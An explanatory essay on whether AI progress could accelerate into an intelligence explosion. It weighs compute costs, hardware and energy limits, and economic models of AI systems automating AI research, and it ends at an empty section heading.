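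Training compute, the computing power used to make a model, is a better measure of the research input. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it had been growing four- to fivefold a year for the leading models. If that pace has continued, the ECI now gains about 7 points for each doubling of training compute. But this figure includes the gains from better methods, as the chess figure does.

Shortages have also raised costs. *Is Compute the New Oil?* reports that Amazon's cloud service raised the hourly price of an H100, a chip that Nvidia has sold since 2022, from $5.19 in August 2026 to $5.97 in October. Older chips normally get cheaper every quarter. When their prices rise instead, developers pay more for the same amount of computing, whether or not ideas are getting harder to find.

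### Why the frontier gets dearer and older capability cheaper

The cost of advancing the frontier has risen, but the price of any fixed level of capability has fallen sharply. In an Epoch AI report cited in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026), Emberson and Roodman found that this price fell by an average of 47 percent per quarter over three years, a 13-fold drop each year. They describe the decline as faster than that of any other transformative technology in history.

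Tabarrok's example is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 answered 75 percent of them correctly at a cost of about $0.30 per question. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna got about the same score for $0.0004 per question, roughly 725 times less. That is a much faster fall than the average of 13-fold a year, which would have cut the price about 47-fold in eighteen months.

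In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year, using what they describe as the largest dataset of the prices of running benchmarks. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less computing power a task needs because of better methods alone, vary even more. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months, or slightly less than threefold a year. Some estimates of how fast developers catch up with a level others have already reached go as high as 60-fold a year.

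Part of the reason is that these figures measure different things. The price of an answer depends on chips, software and the seller's profit margin, so it can fall in a price war even if the technology stays the same. Efficiency in use can also differ from efficiency in training. For example, training a small model for longer than usual costs more, but the finished model is still cheap to run.

Measured efficiency gains also depend on which model the comparison starts from. The first model to reach a given score is rarely designed to be efficient. Other developers then know that the score is possible, and they can train small models on the answers of large ones. A comparison that starts with the first model therefore includes a big one-time saving and can easily overstate how fast efficiency improves at the frontier, where there is no better model to learn from.

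The cost of existing levels of AI capability can fall while the cost of reaching new ones rises, if each new level requires much more work than the last. In the following example, each level takes 30 times as much computing work per task as the level below, and the cost of a given level falls tenfold every year.

| Cost per task | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level A | $1 | $0.10 | $0.01 |
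| Level B | not yet built | $3 | $0.30 |
| Level C | not yet built | not yet built | $9 |

After two years, a customer who is content with level A pays 99 percent less, while one who always wants the best model pays nine times as much. A forecast would therefore show AI becoming either almost free or unaffordable, depending on which customer's bills it was based on.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of the progress on difficult benchmarks was possible only because developers used more expensive models, so a chart of the best scores gives a distorted picture of how much capability a dollar buys. They tried to correct this by recording what each result cost.

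The price of older AI capabilities may matter more for displacement than the price of the most advanced ones. To replace a worker, an employer needs a system that does the job well enough and costs less than the worker. If the price of a given capability falls 13-fold a year, a system that now costs ten times as much as a worker will cost less within a year, even if the most advanced systems don't improve.

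### Whether rising costs rule out a singularity

One argument against a singularity is that each step on a capability index costs more than the last, and since nobody can keep paying more forever, progress must slow down. This argument is sound only if equal steps on the index are equally valuable, budgets have to stop growing, and better efficiency can't replace money.

So far, later steps in AI progress have been worth more to customers than earlier steps of the same size. In Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Spending on AI computing grew only 2.4-fold in each year, while the index rose at roughly the same pace as before. Revenue per index point therefore rose faster than spending per point, although it started from a much lower level. The time horizon has also grown faster than spending. METR's January estimate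 puts its growth at about sevenfold a year since 2023, so spending per hour of time horizon fell by about two thirds a year. Neither comparison measures how much more intelligent the models have become, but companies decide what to spend according to what they can earn.

The assumption about budgets is stronger. If US spending on AI computing kept growing 2.4-fold a year from its 2025 level, it would exceed $18 trillion in 2030, more than half of what the American economy now produces in a year. Spending growth must therefore slow within a few years, even without limits on chips and electricity.

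Progress could slow sooner if investors lose confidence. Robin Hanson argues in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* that the revenue of AI companies has stopped growing at a level far too low to justify their spending, and that people fear a market crash and deep cuts in development. This would be an abrupt change from early 2026, when revenue growth was still speeding up. Investors were still willing to buy when Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a sale that raised a record sum of more than $100 billion according to *Ντάριο Αμοντέι*, an article on the Greek news site Newsbomb. The article also reports that Anthropic has losses of more than $23 billion and commitments of $900 billion, many of them due by 2030. A company with such commitments depends on continued growth, so a downturn could force large cuts to its research budget.

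But flat budgets would slow progress rather than end it. In the example with levels A, B and C, a new level needs 30 times as much work, of which efficiency supplies a factor of ten and higher spending a factor of three. If spending stays the same, the full factor of 30 has to come from efficiency, so each level takes about 18 months instead of 12, and progress continues at two thirds of its former pace. The slowdown could be greater, because efficiency may also improve more slowly if researchers can't buy more computing power for the experiments that lead to better methods.

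The argument is weakest on software efficiency. Suppose each step on the index takes ten times as much effective computing power as the one before, meaning the number of chips multiplied by how efficiently the software uses them. Suppose also that the number of chips is fixed and that AI systems do the research on efficiency. If they need 12 months for the first tenfold improvement, 9 months for the second and 25 percent less time for each one after that, infinitely many steps fit into four years. The process ends in a finite-time singularity even though the effective computing power required rises tenfold with every step. Spending doesn't have to rise, because the extra effective computing power comes from better software.

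Such a sequence would require each improvement to speed up research by more than the next improvement gets harder, and generation times to shrink towards zero, which Ord thinks very unlikely. A shorter sequence could still bring several improvements in quick succession on a constant budget. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from empirical evidence that such feedback could outweigh diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. Naam estimates that the feedback is still five to ten times too weak.

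In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI policy research organization, models whether AI progress can keep accelerating by itself with fixed computing power and a fixed human staff. In his model, more capable systems speed up AI research by taking over a larger share of the tasks, and more efficient systems speed it up by doing more work per unit of computing power on the tasks that AI already does. Capability and efficiency must both improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating, because neither can make up for the other. He estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough and that efficiency is on a "knife-edge." An explosion occurs in 49 percent of his simulations.

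The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about this result, more than all the other quantities in the model combined. Tadepalli therefore calls for better data on efficiency at the frontier. The fall in prices is well documented but is a poor substitute, because much of it comes from developers catching up with levels others had already reached. Outsiders can look up the price of an answer from the newest models, but the leading companies rarely publish how much computing power they used for training.

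## Limits set by chips, energy and physics

Even an explosion driven by better software needs chips, and the chips need electricity. In his December 2025 blog post *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and works at the Allen Institute for AI, argued that these physical needs make such an explosion impossible. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do everything people can, which for Dettmers includes physical work.

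### Dettmers's argument

Dettmers starts from the claim that moving data takes more time and energy than computing on it. A chip has small, fast memories next to its arithmetic units and larger ones farther away, which are slower because signals must travel the extra distance. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but help less with moving data, so memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. Manufacturers could easily add more arithmetic units, but these would sit idle waiting for data.

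Measurements of energy use support him. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put a 16-bit operation at about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and fetching one bit from main memory at about 5 picojoules. Fetching two 16-bit numbers therefore takes roughly a thousand times as much energy as multiplying them. Chips fetch less often by using each number many times. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with *d* rows takes about 2*d*³ operations but moves about 3*d*² numbers, so with 10,000 rows there are more than 6,000 operations for each number moved.

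Dettmers argues that chips have run out of big improvements. He thinks graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips behind most AI, reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Manufacturers then added features that each bring a one-time gain, such as special units for multiplying tables of numbers, faster memory, and arithmetic with 16, then 8, then 4 bits per number. Shorter numbers take less energy to move and multiply, but Dettmers sees no further gain below 4 bits without making something else worse. He expects improvements in connecting whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

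Finally, he argues that linear progress needs exponentially more resources, as it did in chess and weather prediction. He gives a physical reason, that resources take up space and interfere with each other, and an intellectual one, that most new ideas refine old ones and so add little. He argues that better chips used to offset the growing need for computing, but that spending now has to grow exponentially, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling." A superintelligent machine would need exponentially more resources too, so he expects it to fill gaps in what AI can do without setting off runaway improvement.

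Dettmers's claim about chips is too strong. Ho and colleagues cite research showing that GPU energy efficiency doubled about every 2.7 years over 15 years with the number format fixed at 32 bits, so chips improved even without shorter numbers. Korinek and McKelvey's figures also imply that a dollar bought roughly 25 percent more computing each year in 2024 and 2025. But doubling every 2.7 years means growing only about 29 percent a year, while the computing power used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year. Most of that growth came from using more chips, and Dettmers is right that better chips alone can't sustain that pace.

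### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a professor at the University of California San Diego who also works for the computing company Together AI, responded the same month with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu argues that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. Training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often use only about 20 percent of their chips' theoretical computing capacity, and chips answering users' requests often use less than 10 percent. Fu also calls today's models a lagging indicator, because developers trained them on older hardware and had barely begun to use clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips.

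Going from 20 to 100 percent would multiply the computing power of a training run by five, about one year of growth at the recent pace. If 4-bit training doubled the speed again, the gain would be tenfold, or about a year and a half of growth. The gains Fu describes are a reason to expect the limit Dettmers predicts to arrive later, but growth beyond them would still require more chips.

Fu adds that AI already helps write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that control how a chip moves and processes data. This is a small case of recursive self-improvement, since better kernels make it cheaper to train the next model. But the gains are limited, because no kernel can use more than 100 percent of a chip's capacity.

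The two men debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) and largely agreed that AI's impact depends on how useful it is and how widely people adopt it. In a post that month, Dettmers wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90 percent of code and text. He also said that an AI model had written over 95 percent of his essay against AGI, mostly from his dictation. So he expects machines to take over much of what writers and programmers do, despite the physical limits he describes.

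### Electricity, chips and memory

Electricity could limit AI progress within a few years, more because of delays in supplying it than because of its price. Ho and colleagues calculated in 2023 that five years of electricity for an H100 chip, which draws 700 watts, would cost about $3,000, compared with $30,000 for the chip itself. If the price of electricity doubled, the total cost would rise by only 9 percent, so AI companies can afford to outbid most other customers. But new power plants and grid connections can take years. Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Ho and others argue in a 2025 essay, listed in Gwern Branwen's *‘AI hardware’ directory*, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

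Researchers measure training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The largest known run in late 2024 took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A run 400 times as large, at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, would draw 1.8 gigawatts for three months if it used H100 chips at full capacity, and 9 gigawatts at the 20 percent utilization that Fu reports. A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt. If chips' energy efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, 2028 chips could do the same work with about 2 gigawatts, even at 20 percent utilization.

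The same run would need between 2.6 and 13 million H100s, while Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000. Few factories can make such chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need. The recent rise in H100 rental prices suggests that demand is growing faster than supply. Manufacturers can build more factories, so these shortages delay growth but don't limit it permanently.

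### Communication delay

Adding chips isn't enough to scale up a training run, because the chips have to combine their results and update the model after each batch of text before starting the next. With more chips, each one has less to calculate per batch, and eventually combining the results takes longer than calculating them.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, modeled how large a three-month run could get with the technology of the time. They found that chips would start to lose much of their efficiency at about 10²⁸ FLOP, and that a run of more than about 10³¹ FLOP would be impossible with any number of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a companion article from November 2024, puts the two limits at 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³¹. The higher one comes from latency, the minimum delay when one chip sends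 data to another:

$$N \le \frac{B\,t}{80\,m\,\tau}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the values a model adjusts as it learns, *t* is the length of the training run and τ is the latency. *B* is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in a batch, and *m* is the number of layers, which the model must compute one after another. The 80 is 20 tokens of training text per parameter multiplied by four exchanges per layer for every batch. With three months of training, 4 million tokens per batch, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters, and training it takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

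Epoch AI expected runs to reach the efficiency limit in about three years. By its own figures, though, the required 400-fold increase would take nearly four years at four- to fivefold growth a year, which moves the date to late 2028. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected runs to reach the latency limit about three or four years after the efficiency limit. If the trend has continued, the largest runs in late 2026 use roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a twentieth of the amount at which efficiency would fall.

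Both limits depend on how developers train models. Because the computing power needed grows with the square of *N*, doubling the batch size raises the latency limit fourfold, but beyond some point a larger batch adds little to what the model learns. Another paper from late 2024 found that useful batch sizes grow faster than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had assumed. Epoch AI calculated that this would raise the efficiency limit to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which on the same trend would postpone reaching it to the early 2030s. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought better connections between chips could add at most a factor of 100.

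Electricity supply would probably stop such growth before latency did. On H100s at 20 percent utilization, a training run at the latency limit would draw about 9,000 gigawatts, more than twice the world's average electricity generation. Latency would therefore be the limit only if chips became much more efficient.

### Silicon and Landauer's limit

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient ordinary silicon chips can become. A chip uses energy to switch its transistors and to charge the wires between them. Transistors have shrunk for decades, but charging a centimeter of wire to a given voltage takes about as much energy as it did 15 years ago. Energy use grows with the square of the voltage, so lower voltages would help a lot, but at very low voltages transistors leak current and make errors.

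According to a December 2023 estimate, silicon chips can become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, with a range of 40 to 1,000 times. If efficiency has doubled every 2.7 years since the H100 came out in 2022, a factor of about 70 remains. At that pace, chips would reach the central estimate in the early 2040s, or between about 2036 and 2049 across the full range. The estimate does not cover chips that compute with light, combine memory with arithmetic, or recover the energy they use for switching.

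Landauer's limit is much further away. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

of energy as heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k*ᴮ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹, which leaves out the factor ln 2.) Even at their central estimate for silicon, a 4-bit operation would take about 74,000 times this amount. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because an operation erases more than one bit and reliable storage takes extra energy. But the limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased any could in principle use even less.

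### How short a cycle can get

Physical limits also affect how quickly one AI system can follow another, and a finite-time singularity would require this generation time to shrink towards zero. According to Epoch AI, training runs rarely last more than six months, because the hardware and methods would be out of date by the end. Developers can shorten a run by using more chips, but latency limits how far. With Epoch AI's values, the latency formula gives a minimum of about four days for a model with 15 trillion parameters, the size that corresponds to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Training it that fast would take at least 24 times as many chips as a three-month run, so in practice the supply of chips limits how short a run can be.

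Reinforcement learning adds another delay because a model has to finish its attempts at a task before it can learn from them. If every update waited for attempts that take an hour, a 90-day run would have time for only 2,160 updates. Nesov points out in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that slow attempts on older hardware reduce the number of training steps that fit into a few months. Running more attempts in parallel gives the model more to learn from at each step but doesn't make the steps shorter.

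Experiments take time as well. If testing an idea means training a model for a week, a laboratory can run at most 52 tests in a row each year, however quickly its AI researchers think. With enough chips it can test many ideas at once, but it can't start an experiment that builds on another's result until the earlier one finishes.

Making more chips is slower still. A silicon wafer spends months in the factory, and a new factory takes years to build. Dettmers doubts that a superintelligence could speed up the development, manufacture and testing of better memory. An explosion that lasts only a year or two would therefore have to run mostly on existing or already planned chips. It could still be fast if software improved quickly. For example, if AI software doubled in efficiency every three months, it would be 16 times as efficient after a year.

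### Stopping somewhere, soon, or below human level

Growth in computing will almost certainly stop at some point, because energy and matter are finite. But this is compatible with almost any forecast for the next few decades. Even silicon can probably improve by another factor of 70, and machines could change society completely before they reach any of the distant limits.

Whether training runs will soon stop growing depends mainly on electricity, factories and money, which could slow that growth before 2030. Progress in AI could continue even if computing power grows more slowly. Dettmers himself notes that Moonshot AI and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, came close to the best models with far fewer resources, and that such companies might build the best model if they find better methods. But he thinks the transformer, the standard design of language models, is close to the physical optimum,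 which would limit gains from better methods. He gives scaling until the end of 2027, and by September 2026 the best ECI score was still rising about as fast as before.

The claim that AI will stop below human level also assumes that the limits on machines lie below what human intelligence requires. The human brain is evidence against this, because it runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence at very low power. Dettmers argues that human brains can't get any bigger because a pregnant woman couldn't take in enough energy to feed two larger brains, her own and her baby's. That limit doesn't apply to machines, which can draw their energy from a power grid.

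Dettmers gave a better answer in older forum comments, posted as tim_dettmers while he was a PhD student. He argued that the brain packs its computation many orders of magnitude more densely than any classical computer ever will. A silicon copy of it would overheat, he said, and nobody could manufacture its three-dimensional structure. Connecting more chips would not make up for this, because communication limits how large a cluster can usefully get. He expected chips to reach hard physical limits "within a couple of years," and made a similar prediction in 2025.

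Density matters less than it seems, because a computer doesn't have to fit inside a skull or run on 20 watts. Suppose silicon needed a thousand times as much power as the brain for the same work. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 20 kilowatts cost $2 an hour. About 29 H100s draw this much power, and their 2023 price, spread over five years, would add about $20 an hour. At a total of about $22 an hour, the machine would still cost less than many workers. If silicon needed a million times as much power as the brain, the machine would cost about $22,000 an hour and replace hardly anyone, though it would still be physically possible.

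Communication between chips is a real problem for training, but a large computer is not slow compared with a brain. Nerve signals travel at about 100 meters per second and take a millisecond or more to cross the brain, while Epoch AI assumes that an exchange between two chips takes 9 microseconds. The brain's advantage is the enormous number of connections it has working at the same time.

Nobody knows how much less efficient silicon is than the brain, because the amount of computation the brain does is unknown. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate of silicon's efficiency limit, 20 watts would power about 6 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. If the brain does the equivalent of fewer operations than that, silicon could eventually match its efficiency. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives 75 percent odds that a single high-end retail computer from January 2023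 could run a human-level AI, if somebody knew how to build one and had spent a few years making it efficient. The estimate, which the post stresses is a guess, covers running such a system, not training it.

Dettmers's comments also support a weaker conclusion than the title of his later essay. He used "AGI" to mean a machine that makes no "silly" mistakes a competent person would avoid, and he allowed that machines could surpass people in many respects without meeting this standard. He wrote that if AGI only required solving problems better than people on average, he would largely agree with a fellow forecaster who expected it.

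## Experiments and calibrated models of AI doing AI research

Physical limits allow a software-driven explosion if AI systems can improve AI software quickly on existing chips. Economists have begun to estimate how strong this feedback is, and other researchers have tested AI agents on real research questions. Most current estimates put the feedback below the strength it needs to sustain itself, but they differ on how far below, mainly because nobody has good data on how much improvements in AI speed up research.

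### How the feedback loop works

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask under what conditions AI progress could keep speeding up with no growth in human staff or computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and it doesn't have to end in a finite-time singularity.

In the core loop, better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms. A better algorithm is a more efficient one, which needs less computing power to train a model to a given level. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1 percent.

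The elasticities multiply because a change passes through the links one after another. If 1 percent more efficiency brings 2 percent more capability, and 1 percent more capability brings 0.3 percent more research effort, then 1 percent more efficiency brings 0.6 percent more research effort. Halving either elasticity halves the result. If better models didn't help research at all, there would be no loop, however capable they became.

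Jones's growth model supplies the last link, from research effort back to efficiency. With λ for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find, the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times u \times s > 1$$

Here *s* measures how strongly capability responds to efficiency, and *u* measures how strongly research effort responds to capability. Davidson and Ord's version of Jones's model, in which AI does all the research, in effect sets *u* × *s* to 1. Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate *u* × *s* for the present, when people still do much of the research.

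The loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities and distinguish them from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. The condition doesn't include broad capabilities, so AI could keep getting better at improving algorithms, and at similar tasks with checkable answers, while improving slowly at most other work. Narrow progress might still spill over into broad capabilities, for example if it led to models that learn from much less data.

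An acceleration can also be temporary. In one version of the model, training depends on two processes and AI helps to improve only one of them. If each process accounts for half the computing cost, making one of them ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient. Making it a hundred times as efficient raises the overall gain only to 1.98, and the gain stays below 2 however much that process improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary accelerations like this because AI is very likely to be better at some parts of training than at others.

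### One trip round the loop

Cunningham and colleagues set λ/β to 1. On a steady path, this ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort, and efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. They set *s* to 6.5, so doubling training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points. They assume that doubling efficiency adds the same amount.

With these values, the loop sustains itself if each additional ECI point raises research effort by at least 15 percent. The estimate of the actual figure starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies from that time had not clearly shown any gain in productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in spring 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is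 about 9 percent per point, compounded.

The strength of the loop is then about 0.56. A discovery that makes training 10 percent more efficient raises the model's ECI score by 0.62 points. That raises research effort by 5.5 percent, which in the long run makes training another 5.5 percent more efficient. The table shows the gain over further trips around the loop and compares it with a hypothetical case in which each ECI point raises research effort by 20 percent.

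| Gain in efficiency | 9 percent per ECI point | 20 percent per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Initial improvement | 10% | 10% |
| After one trip | 5.5% | 12.0% |
| After two trips | 3.1% | 14.3% |
| After three trips | 1.7% | 17.2% |

In the middle column, the original 10 percent grows to 24 percent before the gains die out. In the right-hand column, each gain leads to a larger one.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. If staff and computing power kept growing as before, a loop with a constant strength of 0.56 would eventually make the ECI rise about 2.3 times as fast as it would without feedback (1/(1 − 0.56)). METR found that Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. In this model, a loop of 0.47 is enough for a lasting speed-up of that size, so the finding doesn't show that progress there has become self-sustaining.

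Some critics doubt that feedback explains the speed-up at all. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but training the final model uses only a small part of a developer's research computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that it used about a tenth at OpenAI in 2024, with experiments using the rest.

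### Why estimates of its strength differ

Naam argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its current strength between 0.1 and 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues' equation can produce either his figure or theirs, depending on how much AI has increased research effort. The table varies only that increase and keeps their other values.

| Assumed effect of AI over the 16 ECI points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop |
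|---|---|---|
| Research effort rose 1.4-fold | 2.1% | 0.14 |
| Research effort doubled | 4.4% | 0.28 |
| Research effort rose fourfold | 9% | 0.56 |
| Only labor, a third of research effort, became four times as productive | 2.9% | 0.19 |
| Research effort rose fourfold, all within the last 8 points | 19% | 1.13 |

The gains of 1.4-fold and twofold are the ends of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey. The row on labor accounts for research also needing computing power. In one estimate, salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, and making that third four times as productive raises total productivity only 1.6-fold. Cunningham and colleagues themselves consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. On these assumptions, Naam's estimate is at least as plausible as theirs.

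The last row points the other way. Dividing the gain evenly over 16 points hides any recent increase in the benefit per point, which Cunningham and colleagues think has probably been growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. In tests of research decisions at Anthropic, Claude models from 2025 did better than human researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time.

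The newest self-reports are higher still. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain in the autumn, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Taken at face value, that increase would be above the threshold if the newer model is less than about 4.5 ECI points better than Mythos 5. METR does not take it at face value, and in its review of Anthropic's February survey it also pointed to earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

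Output data are only a little better. Anthropic says its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculates that if that code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of his colleagues disagree. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about quality and concision, because an agent that writes three lines where a person would write one triples the amount of code without getting more done.

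Controlled experiments would be more convincing, but they have become harder to run. METR's study of experienced programmers in early 2025 found that AI slowed them down. When METR repeated the experiment, more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any of the work without AI. The people who benefit most from AI may therefore be missing from the results. METR (2026) also had trouble measuring how much time programmers spent on tasks when they ran several agents at once. METR believes AI speeds programmers up more than it did in early 2025, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

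The other values are uncertain too. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates that efficiency has grown tenfold a year rather than threefold. Using his estimate roughly doubles λ/β and raises the loop to about 1.2, above the threshold. But if *s* is 6.5 and training compute has kept growing four- to fivefold a year, the ECI should have risen by about 25 points a year, and it actually rose by 14 or 15. Lowering *s* to match the actual rise brings the loop back down to about 0.7.

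In Forethought's report on a software intelligence explosion, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more optimistic about the loop because they consider a later stage, when AI does all the research. If doubling efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers, *u* × *s* is 1 and the outcome depends on λ/β. They think past progress in AI software suggests that this ratio could well be above 1. With Cunningham and colleagues' value of exactly 1, full automation would put the loop at the threshold. The two estimates are therefore compatible, but Eth and Davidson's depends on whether a much larger AI workforce would produce that much more research.

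### Whether more AI researchers find more

In Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. According to Naam (2026), a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes a larger effect, in which doubling research labor makes software improve 2.6 times as fast from the same starting level.

Naam argues that experiments with teams of AI agents show much smaller gains. Extra agents help a team finish many separate jobs sooner but add little to its ability to solve harder problems. In the clearest results he found, each doubling of the team adds no more than the previous one did. If two agents produce twice as much as one, and each later doubling adds the same amount as the first, a hundred agents produce 7.6 times as much as one, and a billion produce 31 times as much.

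Returns of this kind would rule out a runaway acceleration but not a temporary one. If each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of agents and makes the next doubling 15 percent harder, research first speeds up, reaching about three times its original pace after six doublings. Then the added difficulty outweighs the help from extra agents, and after 23 doublings research is slower than at the start.

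How much additional AI researchers speed up progress depends largely on whether AI research is one hard problem or many separate ones. Naam's strongest evidence concerns agents working on the same problem. The researchers Eth and Davidson describe can write different papers, and Naam agrees that output from independent jobs can grow in proportion to the number of workers. But the papers also have to add up to a better model, and ten teams that find the same improvement contribute no more than one team would.

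In September, OpenAI announced a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, or about a hundred years of agent time. Without a comparison between teams of different sizes, nobody can tell whether a thousand agents would also have succeeded.

Naam also cites OpenAI figures in which token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If that relationship continued, doubling the number of experiments would take about 1,200 times as many tokens. However, the number of experiments doesn't measure their quality, and better planning might make some of them unnecessary. The slow growth in experiments could also reflect a shortage of chips to run them on, in which case more agents would help little until the company had more chips.

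METR tested agents on a public contest to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as fast as possible. Based on interviews with contributors, it estimated that human work costs about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. Cunningham and colleagues report that agents found their first improvements cheaply, but further spending soon produced much less improvement than the same money spent on human work. Progress almost stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and a colleague compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly take the fruit within reach. This suggests that agents run out of ideas before they run out of money, though the result comes from a single run on one task.

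### Whether experiments hold up automated research

AI researchers, human or artificial, test their ideas by training models, and this takes chips. Economists ask whether labor and computing power are substitutes, so that more careful thinking can replace some experiments, or complements, so that each is of little use without the other. The standard way to describe this is

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

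where *R* is research effort, *L* is labor and *E* is computing power for experiments. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one can replace the other. The table shows how much research effort increases if AI multiplies labor while the chips stay the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy to replace) | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |
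| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could at most double research effort, but there is no limit with an elasticity of 2. All three rows start from the same situation, and past changes have been small, so it is hard to tell which row applies.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from the staff and computing power of four AI developers. They found that labor and computing power are substitutes in one version of their model, but complements in another that takes into account that experiments need more computing power as the best models grow. The results differ because of one assumption, about whether small experiments show what will work in a large model. Cunningham and colleagues, who include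 both Whitfill and Wu, call the result inconclusive.

Some evidence suggests that small experiments aren't enough. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for the largest training runs 2.5-fold a year, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme case, a new algorithm would help only a developer who also had more computing power, and an intelligence explosion on a fixed number of chips would soon stop. But developers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models. With a fixed number of chips, they would have a reason to look for methods that work at smaller scales.

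Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, find suggestive but very uncertain evidence that returns to software research are high enough for an intelligence explosion. They criticize both the data and the models. Jones wrote his equation for an economy whose inputs grow by a few percent a year, while an intelligence explosion would increase them by orders of magnitude within a few years. A developer could test the equation by randomly giving some teams more AI labor and others more computing power, then comparing what they achieve. A reader of their post objected that it would be more useful to study what still prevents AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its inability to learn on the job.

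In a rare assessment from inside an AI company, METR saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithms, computing power or data at Anthropic would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But Infobae reports that METR's understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and that it has little confidence in this conclusion. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic removed the analysis from the public version, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

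### Two research questions for AI agents

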